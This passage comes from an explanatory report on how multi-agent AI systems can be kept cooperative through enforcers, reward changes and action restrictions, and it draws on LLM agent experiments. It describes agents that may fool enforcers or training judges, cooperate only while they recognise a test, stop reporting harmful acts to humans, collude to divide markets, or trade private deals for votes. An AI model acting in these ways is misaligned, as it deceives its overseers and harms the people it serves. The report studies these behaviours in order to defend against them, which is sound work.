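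If this is right, anyone who can build a trustworthy enforcer could use the same methods to build trustworthy agents. But trustworthy agents may still need an enforcer, because an agent that faithfully serves its company has a reason to hoard slots at other companies' expense. The participant in the second discussion assumed that the alignment problem was solved, and wanted enforcement to deal with people who use obedient AI systems to do harm.

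An enforcer may also be easier to make trustworthy than the agents it oversees. An agent that runs a company's deliveries takes thousands of different actions, while the enforcer at the warehouse only has to decide whether a company left its slots unused without a good reason. People can test the enforcer on staged cases, re-examine its decisions and compare its error rates across companies. Its builder can also restrict it to issuing penalties up to a fixed limit, so that it can't move money or change its own rules. A general-purpose agent would be much less useful under such restrictions.

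The strength of this argument depends on the standard of conduct being enforced. Counting apples or unused slots takes little intelligence, but judging whether a capable agent has disguised a defection may take as much intelligence as disguising it. An enforcer that reads the agent's explanations also gives the agent a chance to persuade it. As the enforcer's task becomes broader, the enforcer becomes more like the agents, and the view that relying on an enforcer restates the alignment problem becomes more convincing. The weaker overseer that Bergemann, Koh and Morris suggest might help, but their results are only theoretical.

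Checking a sample of decisions also works better against regular dishonesty than against a single betrayal. Suppose an enforcer makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them dishonest, and people re-examine a random 20%. They will find about ten of the dishonest ones, and the chance of missing them all is around one in 70,000. But if the enforcer is honest until one decision matters enough to cheat on, there is an 80% chance that nobody re-examines that decision. Solving this with more sampling would take reviewers much more work. It is better to limit what the enforcer can do in any one decision and require human approval for the few that exceed the limit.

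People also need to be able to remove an enforcer that proves untrustworthy. In the Stag Hunt, agents that trust each other can dismiss their enforcer, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation collapses without one. A group in that position may tolerate a bad enforcer rather than go back to mutual defection, so it should have a replacement ready before it hands over any power.

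## Choosing between enforcement and changing the agents' rewards

A group that can't cooperate without its enforcer has to keep it, which is a reason to consider changing the agents' reward functions instead. A developer who makes agents care about the group doesn't have to inspect them or worry about who controls the enforcer. But the developer has to change the rewards of every agent that matters, and the changes have to last.

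### Where the two methods coincide

For a learner still in training, it can make no difference which method the developer uses. Recall that without a cap, the planner of Baumann and colleagues could pay each player whatever the other earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would then learn from these numbers:

| What the player and its partner do | Own payoff | Payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
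| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cooperating now earns a player 2 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. A developer could give the learner the same four rewards by rewriting the reward function to score each player on the group's total.

The learning rule shows that the match is exact. Each learner of 2018 takes the step

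$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i\,(\nabla_i V_i + \nabla_i V_i^p),$$

where $V_i$ is what it expects to earn from the game and $V_i^p$ is what it expects from the planner. If $V_i^p$ is the sum of what the others expect to earn, the bracket becomes $\nabla_i V$, the effect of the learner's behaviour on the total. Two learners that start with the same $\theta$, one with payments and one with a rewritten reward function, take the same steps and end up behaving the same way.

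This holds only while the agent is learning from the payments. After training, a payment may still affect what the agent does, but it no longer shapes the agent's aims. The enforcer must also see everything that the rewritten reward function would score.

Paying agents to cooperate is also expensive if the payments are real money rather than numbers in a training run. The enforcer would pay out 6 per round when both players cooperate, as much as the game itself produces. Penalties avoid this expense.

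### Retraining one agent out of two

The methods give different results when the agents have different owners. If only one owner retrains its agent to maximise the total reward, that agent will always cooperate with a defector, because the total is 4 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. Its owner then gets 0 and the defector's owner gets 4.

If every defection is penalized by 2, there is no such victim. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, and one that defects against a defector gets −1 instead of 0. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 3.

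The owners' decision about retraining has the same payoffs as the original Prisoner's Dilemma. If both retrain, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 4. The owners have therefore moved the dilemma from the agents to themselves. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to building unselfish motives into agents, which is that a self-interested owner may have no good reason to adopt them.

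An authority could order all the owners to retrain their agents, but it would then have to check that they had done so, and a reward function is harder to see from outside than an action. Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognise agents that broke such an order, but they had examples of both compliant and non-compliant agents to train it on. Changing the rewards of independently owned agents therefore still requires an enforcer, unless each owner can trust or verify what the others have done.

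### Sharing rewards under a contract

Willis and colleagues propose a way to make the change worthwhile for every owner. The agents agree beforehand to keep a share $s$ of whatever they earn and to hand the rest to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own earnings by 1, of which it keeps $s$. It also lowers the partner's earnings by 3, and the player would have received $1-s$ of that. Cooperating is better when

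$$3(1-s) > s,$$

which means that each player must keep less than three quarters.

With $s = 0.7$, a player that defects against a cooperator keeps 2.8, so it does better by cooperating and getting 3. The defector must hand over the other 1.2 of its 4 to the cooperator, which would otherwise get 0. A retrained agent gets no such transfer when it meets a defector. If both owners sign the contract, each gets 3, compared with 1 without it.

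Larger groups have to share more when each act of cooperation benefits everyone else. In a three-player version where each act gives 1.5 to both of the others, the most players can keep of what they earn falls from 75% to 60%. With $n$ players, the limit is $3/(n+2)$, so ten players could each keep at most a quarter. The limit stays at 75% if each act benefits only one neighbour and the players share only with whoever can help them. A group should therefore find out who affects whom before deciding how to share rewards.

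Changing the agents' rewards appeals to builders because nobody has to judge whether an action was right. They only have to measure what each agent earned and transfer the agreed share. But the earnings must be in a currency that all the agents value equally, and an agent that can hide its earnings can evade the contract. An enforcer is also still needed to hold the agents to their promise. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, which rely on a third party, or smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the transfer automatically.

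### Using a little of each

A developer may be able to make an agent somewhat less selfish without making it care about others as much as about itself. Let $w$ be the weight the agent gives to the other player's payoff. Defecting still brings the agent 1, but it now counts the other player's loss of 3 as a loss of $3w$, so the temptation becomes

$$g = 1 - 3w.$$

At $w = 1/3$ the temptation is gone. This is equivalent to the contract under which a player keeps 75% of its own reward and gets 25% of its partner's, because the partner's reward then counts a third as much to the player as its own.

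Below that point, the agent still needs an enforcer, but the enforcer can be less accurate. The penalty must satisfy $F(y-x) > g$, so the required gap between the hit rate and the false-penalty rate shrinks as the temptation shrinks.

| Weight $w$ | Temptation | Gap $y-x$ needed at $F=3$ | Accuracy needed at $F=3$ | Penalty needed at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% | 1.25 |
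| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 62% | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 52% | 0.13 |

Giving the agents a weight of 0.2 cuts the required gap from 0.33 to 0.13. It also reduces how much cooperators lose from the enforcer's mistakes, because the penalty can be smaller. At 90% accuracy, a cooperator loses an average of about 0.13 per round if the agents are selfish and 0.05 if the weight is 0.2.

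Another advantage of a weight of 0.2 over full concern for the total is that the agent defends itself against a defector when there is no enforcer. It scores 1.2 by defecting and 0.8 by cooperating (0 for itself plus 0.2 times 4).

The saving disappears if some of the agents keep their old aims. An enforcer with a gap of 0.2 and a penalty of 3 makes the expected loss from defecting 0.6, which deters an agent whose temptation is 0.4 but not a selfish one whose temptation is 1. The selfish agents will then exploit the less selfish ones, who keep cooperating. The enforcer is partly the cause, because without it the less selfish agents would have defended themselves. It is safer to set the penalty high enough to deter the most selfish agent that might take part, and to treat any concern for others as a safety margin.

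Penalties may also reduce that concern. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that the parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

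The same thing can happen in the formula. Suppose agents start with a weight of 0.4, so they have no reason to defect, and someone adds an enforcer as a precaution, with an expected penalty of 0.5 for defecting. If the penalty makes the agents see defection as acceptable as long as they take the penalty, and their weight drops to 0.1, the temptation rises to 0.7. That is more than the penalty, so the agents now gain by defecting. An LLM agent trained on human writing might react as the parents did, but nobody should assume it will. A builder can check by measuring how much the agents cooperate before the penalty is introduced, while it applies, and after it is removed.

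### Agents that dislike inequality

Agents can also learn to care about how their rewards compare with other agents' rewards. Economists have used this idea to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games. For two players, the score is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha\,\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \beta\,\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

The $\alpha$ term lowers the agent's reward when the other player is ahead, which works like envy. The $\beta$ term lowers it when the agent itself is ahead, which works like guilt.

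Take an agent with $\beta = 0.5$ and no envy. If it defects against a cooperator, it scores 4 minus half of the difference of 4, which is 2. The other three scores stay at 3, 0 and 1. These are the payoffs of the Stag Hunt from the 2018 experiment. Guilt of this strength has removed the greed from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left the fear, so the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. As in that experiment, two such agents may need an enforcer only at the start. (Envy makes the start harder. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent has to be 75% sure that its partner will cooperate, instead of 50%.)

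Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried this with groups of five learners in two games. Harvest resembles the orchard game described earlier. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Players could fine each other in both games. The learners were small neural networks, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but the pattern it found still matters.

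Guilt improved cooperation a lot in Cleanup when enough agents had it, but only slightly in Harvest, even when all five did. Envy didn't improve cooperation in Cleanup but helped a lot in Harvest, where one envious agent among five was enough. Changing that agent's reward function turned it into an enforcer that fined the others when they overharvested, so they stopped.

An envious agent may be a poor enforcer because it penalises agents that are ahead. In Harvest, those were mostly the ones taking too many apples, but at the warehouse it might penalise a company that earns more because it unloads faster. The agents in the experiment could also see a running average of everybody's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to publish.

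Hughes and colleagues explain the benefit partly by timing. An agent that takes too many apples gains at once, but the damage appears much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Inequality appears as soon as one agent pulls ahead, so the envy or guilt comes early enough for the learner to associate it with the action. They add that training agents on the group's reward doesn't work well either, because an agent that gets that reward whatever it does may never learn to contribute. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

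### A language model trained on its group's reward

Eight years later, large language models could learn from a group's reward well enough to work as a team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. They share files and a message board, and the training rewards all of them for their joint result, without estimating each copy's contribution. The 147 training environments included programming, research and betting tasks. Specialists offered each other help in 10% of team runs at the start of training, and in up to about 60% later.

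The researchers then tested versions of the model from different stages of training in games it hadn't trained on. In one, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. At step 50, the players contributed 49% on average. This rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and rose again to 51% at step 200. All the versions began the game generously, but the later ones gave less as it went on. From step 150 on, nobody contributed anything in the last round in 71% of the runs, compared with 23% at step 100.

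When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Anyone who checked the model at step 100 and concluded that it no longer needed enforcement would have been wrong at step 150.

In one version of the Stag Hunt, eight players choose between a stag, which they catch only if at least six of them go after it, and a hare, which is worth 4 to whoever takes it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The players' reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff and uncertainty about what the others would do, but it didn't mention their own interests more often. This suggests that they avoided the stag more out of fear that too few others would join than out of greed. A trustworthy guarantor might remove that fear with fewer resources than further training would need.

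Caring about one's own group is also different from caring about everyone. In a game with two teams, the players could keep their tokens, give them to their team, use them against the other team or put them into a pool for all eight players. The pool never got more than 1% of the tokens. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of the tokens to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. A company that trains its agents to work well together could still end up with agents that harm other companies by hoarding slots.

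An enforcer that depends on agents to inform on each other could lose its source of information if the developer trains them for teamwork. During such training, agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became much less likely to tell a human about them. In a scenario about a cyberattack, an agent reported it in 77% of runs at step 50 and in none from step 186 on. In the third scenario, about a falsified safety report, the reporting rate fell from 68% to below 40% and then mostly recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting may have fallen because the training didn't reward agents for reporting to outsiders.

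These results don't prove that the group's reward caused the changes, because the researchers lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. The drop in contributions might have happened with any reward. The agents also never received the group's reward in these games. If the developer had scored them on the total in the common-pot game, they would probably have learned to contribute. The experiment shows that an agent may cooperate on the tasks it trained on and behave quite differently in a new one.

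### Making an action impossible

Penalties and changed rewards leave an agent able to defect, but restricting its actions doesn't. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) compares the assumptions behind the three approaches. Outside rewards and penalties work only if the agents respond to them in similar ways and the enforcer can supply enough of them. Making the agents more cooperative requires access to how they choose their actions. Restricting actions requires none of these, but someone must control the channel through which the agents act.

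Restriction is trivial in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because forbidding defection leaves each player with only one action. Oesterle therefore gives examples with three actions. In the first, action A is nearly useless, and B and C form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which B is cooperation and C is defection.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
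| First agent plays B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent plays C | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Banning whatever selfish agents happen to be doing can help, but it can also easily make things worse. In the first example, both agents play C if left alone and get 1 each. If C is forbidden, B is the better choice whatever the other agent does, and both get 2. In the second example, both agents again play C if left alone, but they get 4 each. The best outcome is a total of 9, with one agent playing B and the other C. Forbidding C rules out that outcome and limits the agents to a total of at most 4, compared with the 8 they got without the ban.

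An agent that the enforcer blocks by mistake loses only what the action was worth, rather than the amount of a penalty. Restriction is sometimes described as an infinite penalty, a resemblance Oesterle notes, but that description is misleading about such mistakes. If the enforcer wrongly penalises 5% of a cooperator's actions and the penalty is 4, the cooperator loses 0.2 per action on average. If it instead blocks 5% of legitimate bookings, each worth 1, the average loss is 0.05 per booking.

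Restriction also affects rich and poor agents alike, whereas penalties often don't. Oesterle tested this with simulated drivers on road networks where closing a road can shorten everybody's journey, because the road draws too many drivers onto the same busy stretches. On a random network of 59 junctions, closing a road and charging tolls each cut travel times by about 3%. Drivers who cared more about money had longer journeys than other drivers under the tolls, but not when the road was closed. On another family of networks, closures did a few percentage points better than tolls, and much better if the tolls counted as a cost to the drivers. The comparison is somewhat biased towards closures, because Oesterle had picked a random network where a closure helps and already knew which roads to close.

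The best choice of roads to close can also depend on who is travelling. In one small network, closing one road cuts the trip on the main route from 17 time steps to 15 but lengthens the trip on a second route from 25 to 26. Closing another road as well gives drivers on the second route their best time, 24 steps, but slows drivers on the main route to 18. Someone therefore has to keep watching the traffic and changing the closures.

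Choosing which actions to forbid is hard to automate. If an agent has 20 possible actions, there are more than a million combinations to forbid, and removing one more action may change nothing or change everybody's behaviour at once. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues let a program learn by trial and error which actions to forbid, without knowing the agents' goals. This worked better than leaving the agents alone or dictating every action. The program learned, without being told to, to leave the agents some choice, because they were good at things it couldn't do itself.

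Restriction handles two kinds of defection badly. The first is failing to act, because a restriction can't easily make an agent do something. The warehouse's booking system can refuse a company an eleventh slot, but it can't make the company use the ten it has. The second occurs where agents should do different things, because a single rule for everybody fails there. In Cleanup, for example, some agents have to clear the waste while others pick apples. Oesterle suggests lotteries for such cases, such as a motorway entrance that opens for each car with a 30% chance. The lottery treats everybody equally on average, though not on any particular day.

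The most important requirement for a restriction is that agents cannot get around it. Oesterle and colleagues distinguish norms, which an agent can violate, from rules that make violation impossible. The operator of a digital platform can set such rules because every action reaches the platform as a message that it can refuse. Outside a platform, a ban that an agent can get around is only a norm, however strictly it is worded, so evasion matters as much as it does for penalties.

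### Which method suits which case

An enforcer has to detect violations while the agents are at work. A developer who changes the agents' rewards only has to detect violations during training, and can build a simulation in which everything is visible. If agents can mislead each other in private messages that nobody else may read, the enforcer is no more likely to penalize an agent that misled another than one that didn't, so no penalty will help. An agent that cares enough about the others has no reason to mislead them. But it may not still care outside the simulation, as the Avalon-M1 results suggest, and nobody will be able to check because the messages are private.

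When a single defection would do irreparable harm, changing the agents' rewards is no safer than penalizing defection, because an agent that prefers to cooperate may still defect occasionally. In these cases, restricting what agents can do should come first, even if it also blocks some legitimate actions. Changed rewards and penalties can then reduce how often agents try to get around the restrictions.

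An enforcer is the better choice when standards change often. The warehouse can publish a new limit one day and apply it the next, at least to agents that can read it. Retraining takes longer, every owner has to do it, and a mistake in the new reward function may remain in agents that nobody updates. An agent that has learned to pursue the group's total might not need a new rule, because it can work out what to do in the new situation, but it would have to be very capable.

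If the agents are more capable than the enforcer, penalties become unreliable, because the enforcer will miss the cleverest defections. A simple restriction is less affected, because the booking system can refuse an agent an eleventh slot without understanding why the agent wants it. Changing the rewards lets the developer take as long as necessary to examine each training run and repeat it under different conditions, but the training scores still depend on a person or program judging what the agent did. An agent that can fool the enforcer may also fool that judge, and the training would then reward it for being convincing.

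All three methods need somebody to know what is right. The enforcer needs a standard of conduct, the developer needs a measure to put into the reward function, and whoever restricts actions needs to know which ones to forbid. Maximising the group's total payoff is only one possible standard. Willis and colleagues mention another, which is to maximise the payoff of the worst-off player. An agent with that aim would cooperate with a cooperator, making the lowest payoff 3 instead of 0, and defect against a defector, making it 1 instead of 0. It would be much harder to exploit than an agent that maximises the total, although both aims sound equally unselfish. Putting the standard into the reward function doesn't make the right one easier to find, and it may make a bad one harder to notice.

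| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer trains all the agents | Change their rewards | They may behave differently on new tasks |
| Several owners, and violations are visible | Enforcer, with any concern for others as a safety margin | False penalties and evasion |
| Several owners, and earnings are easier to measure than conduct | Contract to share rewards | Hidden earnings, and very large shares in big groups |
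| Agents cooperate only if they expect others to | Guarantor, or an enforcer for the start | Trust may break down again later |
| Violations are visible in simulation but not in use | Change the rewards of all the agents | One owner who doesn't can exploit the rest |
| The standard changes often | Enforcer with published rules | Agents that learn slowly or can't read |
| One defection would do irreparable harm | Action restriction | Blocked legitimate actions, and ways around the block |
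| Agents are more capable than the enforcer | Simple restrictions together with changed rewards | Agents that deceive whoever scores them |
| Nobody can say which actions or results are right | None of them until the people affected have settled this | Agents that reliably do the wrong thing |

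## Trying the enforcer out on capable agents

The conditions for deterrence assume that an agent compares what it would gain and lose by defecting. An LLM agent might do this, but it might also follow a habit from its training text, misread the rules or, like people, become less cooperative after an unfair penalty. A builder can see how agents respond by testing the enforcer on the kind of agents it will oversee, in a simulation where defections do no real harm.

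### Running the trial in stages

Suppose hoarding at the shared warehouse gains an agent 1 and the penalty is 4. The first runs have no enforcer. Everything else has to be the same as in the later runs, including the agents' memory and the messages they can send, or the builder won't know what caused a change. If the agents already cooperate without the enforcer, the later runs can't show whether it works, so the builder needs larger temptations or more selfish agents.

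The next runs use an enforcer that never makes a mistake, which is possible because the simulation records every action. If the agents still hoard, better detection won't help. The penalty may be too small, or the agents may not treat it as a loss. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible penalties for LLM agents, such as rejecting an agent's output, lowering its score or giving it fewer valuable transactions. An agent may respond to one penalty and ignore another, so the trial should use the one that the real enforcer will use.

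The builder then adds mistakes at chosen rates and compares the results with the prediction that agents cooperate when $F(y-x)$ exceeds 1.

| Run | Hit rate | False-penalty rate | $F(y-x)$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0% | 0% | 0 | Defect |
| Faultless enforcer | 100% | 0% | 4 | Cooperate |
| Fairly accurate | 60% | 10% | 2 | Cooperate |
| Same gap, more false penalties | 90% | 40% | 2 | Cooperate, but lose 1.6 per action |
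| Gap too small | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | Defect |

If agents cooperate less at 90% and 40% than at 60% and 10%, false penalties are doing more damage than the formula allows for.

The agents also need time to adapt. They can keep notes from round to round, and somebody should act as an owner who rewrites an agent's instructions each time it fails to get round the enforcer. One or two attempts aren't enough. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, gave attackers in a simulated market six successive sets of instructions. The most harmful of the first five lowered honest traders' earnings by 6.7%, and one raised them by 14%. The sixth lowered them by 13.3%. It had the attackers mention real trades, make uncheckable claims about other traders' motives, and send many bait offers. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are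 uncertain, but a tester who stopped after five attempts would have missed the worst attack.

Next, the builder changes the environment so that the standard of conduct is wrong. Suppose the enforcer normally penalises 85% of hoarders and 5% of honest companies. Then a road closure makes most lorries late, and the enforcer penalises 60% of honest companies for unused slots. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 80 points to 25, so $F(y-x)$ falls from 3.2 to 1, which no longer exceeds the temptation. The trial should measure how long it takes somebody to notice and suspend the rule.

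Finally, the builder switches the enforcer off to see whether the agents keep cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed when Baumann and colleagues removed their planner. The builder runs this test twice, once telling the agents and once not. If they aren't told, the time until they start defecting shows how long the enforcer could fail undetected without causing harm.

### What to measure

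Besides cooperation, the builder needs to record the false-penalty rate, the total cost of enforcement and the number of violations that have moved elsewhere. The cost includes inspections, penalties that nobody receives as income, and whatever agents spend on evasion. If hoarding falls from 30 slots a week to 5 while the number of lorries blocking the loading bays rises from 2 to 20, the agents have mostly changed how they defect.

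A trial should count false penalties against malfunctioning agents separately. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for groups of agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, quarantines broken agents, which limits their influence without moving them closer to a permanent restriction. They can return once repaired. The protocol also judges agents over 50 rounds, so occasional errors seldom add up to a severe sanction. Its argument that this keeps false penalties rare is informal, so a trial should include some deliberately broken agents and count how many the enforcer treats as defectors.

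### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose an agent has 300 opportunities to defect under the enforcer and takes none of them. If it defects with probability $v$ each time, the chance of this result is $(1-v)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$v = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

This result therefore rules out violation rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero. At a warehouse with 10,000 bookings a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 violations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a violation, and a single violation in 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

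The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 opportunities came from ten runs of 30, and when one agent finds a way round the enforcer, the others in its run copy it. The builder then has only ten independent results, and ten runs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 26% per run.

More importantly, the limit applies only if agents later behave as they did in the trial. An agent that can recognise a test might cooperate during it and defect afterwards, much as some US counties had cleaner air on monitored days. Agents can also change without intending to deceive. Avalon-M1 contributed generously at one point in its training and much less 50 steps later. The builder therefore needs a new trial whenever the model or its instructions change, or the temptation grows. The defections that a builder keeps staging after launch also help reveal such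 changes in behaviour, because agents can't easily tell them from ordinary work.

### Groups whose members punish each other

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large experiment on sanctions among LLM agents. Seven copies of a model played together for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which grew by 60% and was shared equally among the members. In one group, members could then reward or punish each other. A reward moved one token to another member, and a punishment used up one of the punisher's tokens and took three from the target.

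When all seven agents are in one group, each gains 0.77 for every token it keeps, so one punishment cancels the gain from keeping almost four tokens.

An agent earns 40 per round if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything. Without punishments, average earnings would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed. The last column of the table shows how far actual earnings fell below that, which is roughly the amount lost to punishment.

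| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
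| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The five rows for o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed a fair amount but punished each other so much that they would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished at all. GPT-4o earned the most and practically never punished. (The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the others from five.)

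Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation, but this doesn't mean reasoning models would ignore an outside enforcer. In the experiment, agents could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. One o1-mini agent explained that keeping everything was its best strategy in the group without sanctions, because nobody there could enforce cooperation. An agent that reasons this way might cooperate if it couldn't avoid sanctions by switching groups. The models that cooperated most also joined the group with sanctions most often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sanctions from existing differences between the agents that chose them and those that didn't.

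*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) removed that choice. Copies of Qwen 2.5 models played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with and without a punishment stage. As in the Bonn experiment on unreliable information, players lost 0.6 for each token they contributed. The table shows the average contribution in the last round.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
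|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

In comparable experiments with people, punishment raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Whom the models punished explains part of the difference. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gave them a reason to contribute less. But this pattern was unstable and varied with the wording of the instructions.

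The 32-billion-parameter model did punish low contributors more. Each extra token an agent contributed was associated with 0.25 less punishment. If that figure is in punishment points, each of which removes three tokens from the punished agent, contributing a token saved 0.75 tokens and lost 0.6. Agents would then have gained by contributing, yet contributions still fell slightly, so they apparently didn't work out how the penalties affected them. They also didn't change their behavior in the last round when told about it, although a purely selfish player has no reason to contribute then.

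Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo's program counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the true amount was probably higher. The experiment gives reason not to assume that any penalty will deter an LLM agent, but it tested only small models from one family, and the punishments came from other players, who punished erratically. An outside enforcer that always targets the right agent might have done better.

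### A manager who is also a player

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an outside enforcer. Five agents, one of them the manager, paid into a common pot for 20 rounds. The manager saw everyone's contributions and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments, which took three tokens each, and another 10 on rewards. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. In most experiments, the five agents were copies of one model.

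An agent that keeps all its tokens earns 13.6 more than if it contributed them all, because each token in the pot returns only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it. The manager can take at most 30 tokens per round, which is enough to deter two complete free riders but not four. The manager also contributes, shares in the pot and pays for punishments from its own earnings, so it isn't a disinterested third party.

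Grok cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one, but only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. In another part of the study, allowing both public and private messages without a manager raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's from 0% to 62%. With a manager as well, Qwen reached between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose the manager. Most of the improvement for these two models may therefore have come from communication.

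The figures also vary a lot between runs. Two parts of the study had no manager and no messages, so they should have given the same results. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, and DeepSeek 64% and 97%. Each setup had only a few runs, and Seyedin and colleagues say their figures are point estimates without statistical tests. They also count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that contributes one token out of 20 is scored the same as one that contributes all 20.

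The comparison between mixed groups is fairer, because all of them could talk. With an elected manager, groups containing five of the six models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen still reached 99.5%, but the other five groups fell to between 80.5% and 90%. In those with both Qwen and Grok, the two were contributing almost nothing by the last round. This suggests a manager does help when a group contains more than one persistent free rider, though each group had only two runs without a manager.

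In another part, a manager from one model family oversaw four workers from another. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, though none of these managers ever punished or rewarded a worker. The workers may have feared a penalty, followed the manager's example or responded to its messages. Removing the manager's power to punish, without telling the workers, would separate the effect of the threat from the effects of the manager's example and messages.

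The study also varied how visible punishments were. When everyone could see them, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions by more than the researchers' tolerance. When the target didn't know who had punished it, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% either way. These differences are small for so few runs, but they are consistent with the case for publishing an enforcer's decisions.

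When the manager received no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals, often for votes. With a salary of 5 tokens per round, every model except GPT-4o did. The researchers haven't yet checked their classification of these messages against human judgement, so the exact numbers may change. Elections did little to correct this dealmaking, since the incumbent lost only 4 of 48 elections in mixed groups and none of 27 in single-model groups.

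### Institutions outside the group

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included a true third party. Pairs of LLM agents ran competing firms that sold the same two goods, and each round they decided how much of each good to produce. The more they produced, the lower the price. Earlier research had found that such agents often divide the market, with each firm supplying one good. Dividing the market is cooperation between the firms, but defection if the group includes their customers, who pay more.

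The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the instructions forbade collusion but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program monitored quantities, prices and market shares for signs that the firms were dividing the market. A firm it flagged received a warning, then fines and finally a suspension, with ways to return to good standing.

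Without rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. With the institution, 5 of 90 did (5.6%), and average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, so some market division remained. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement.

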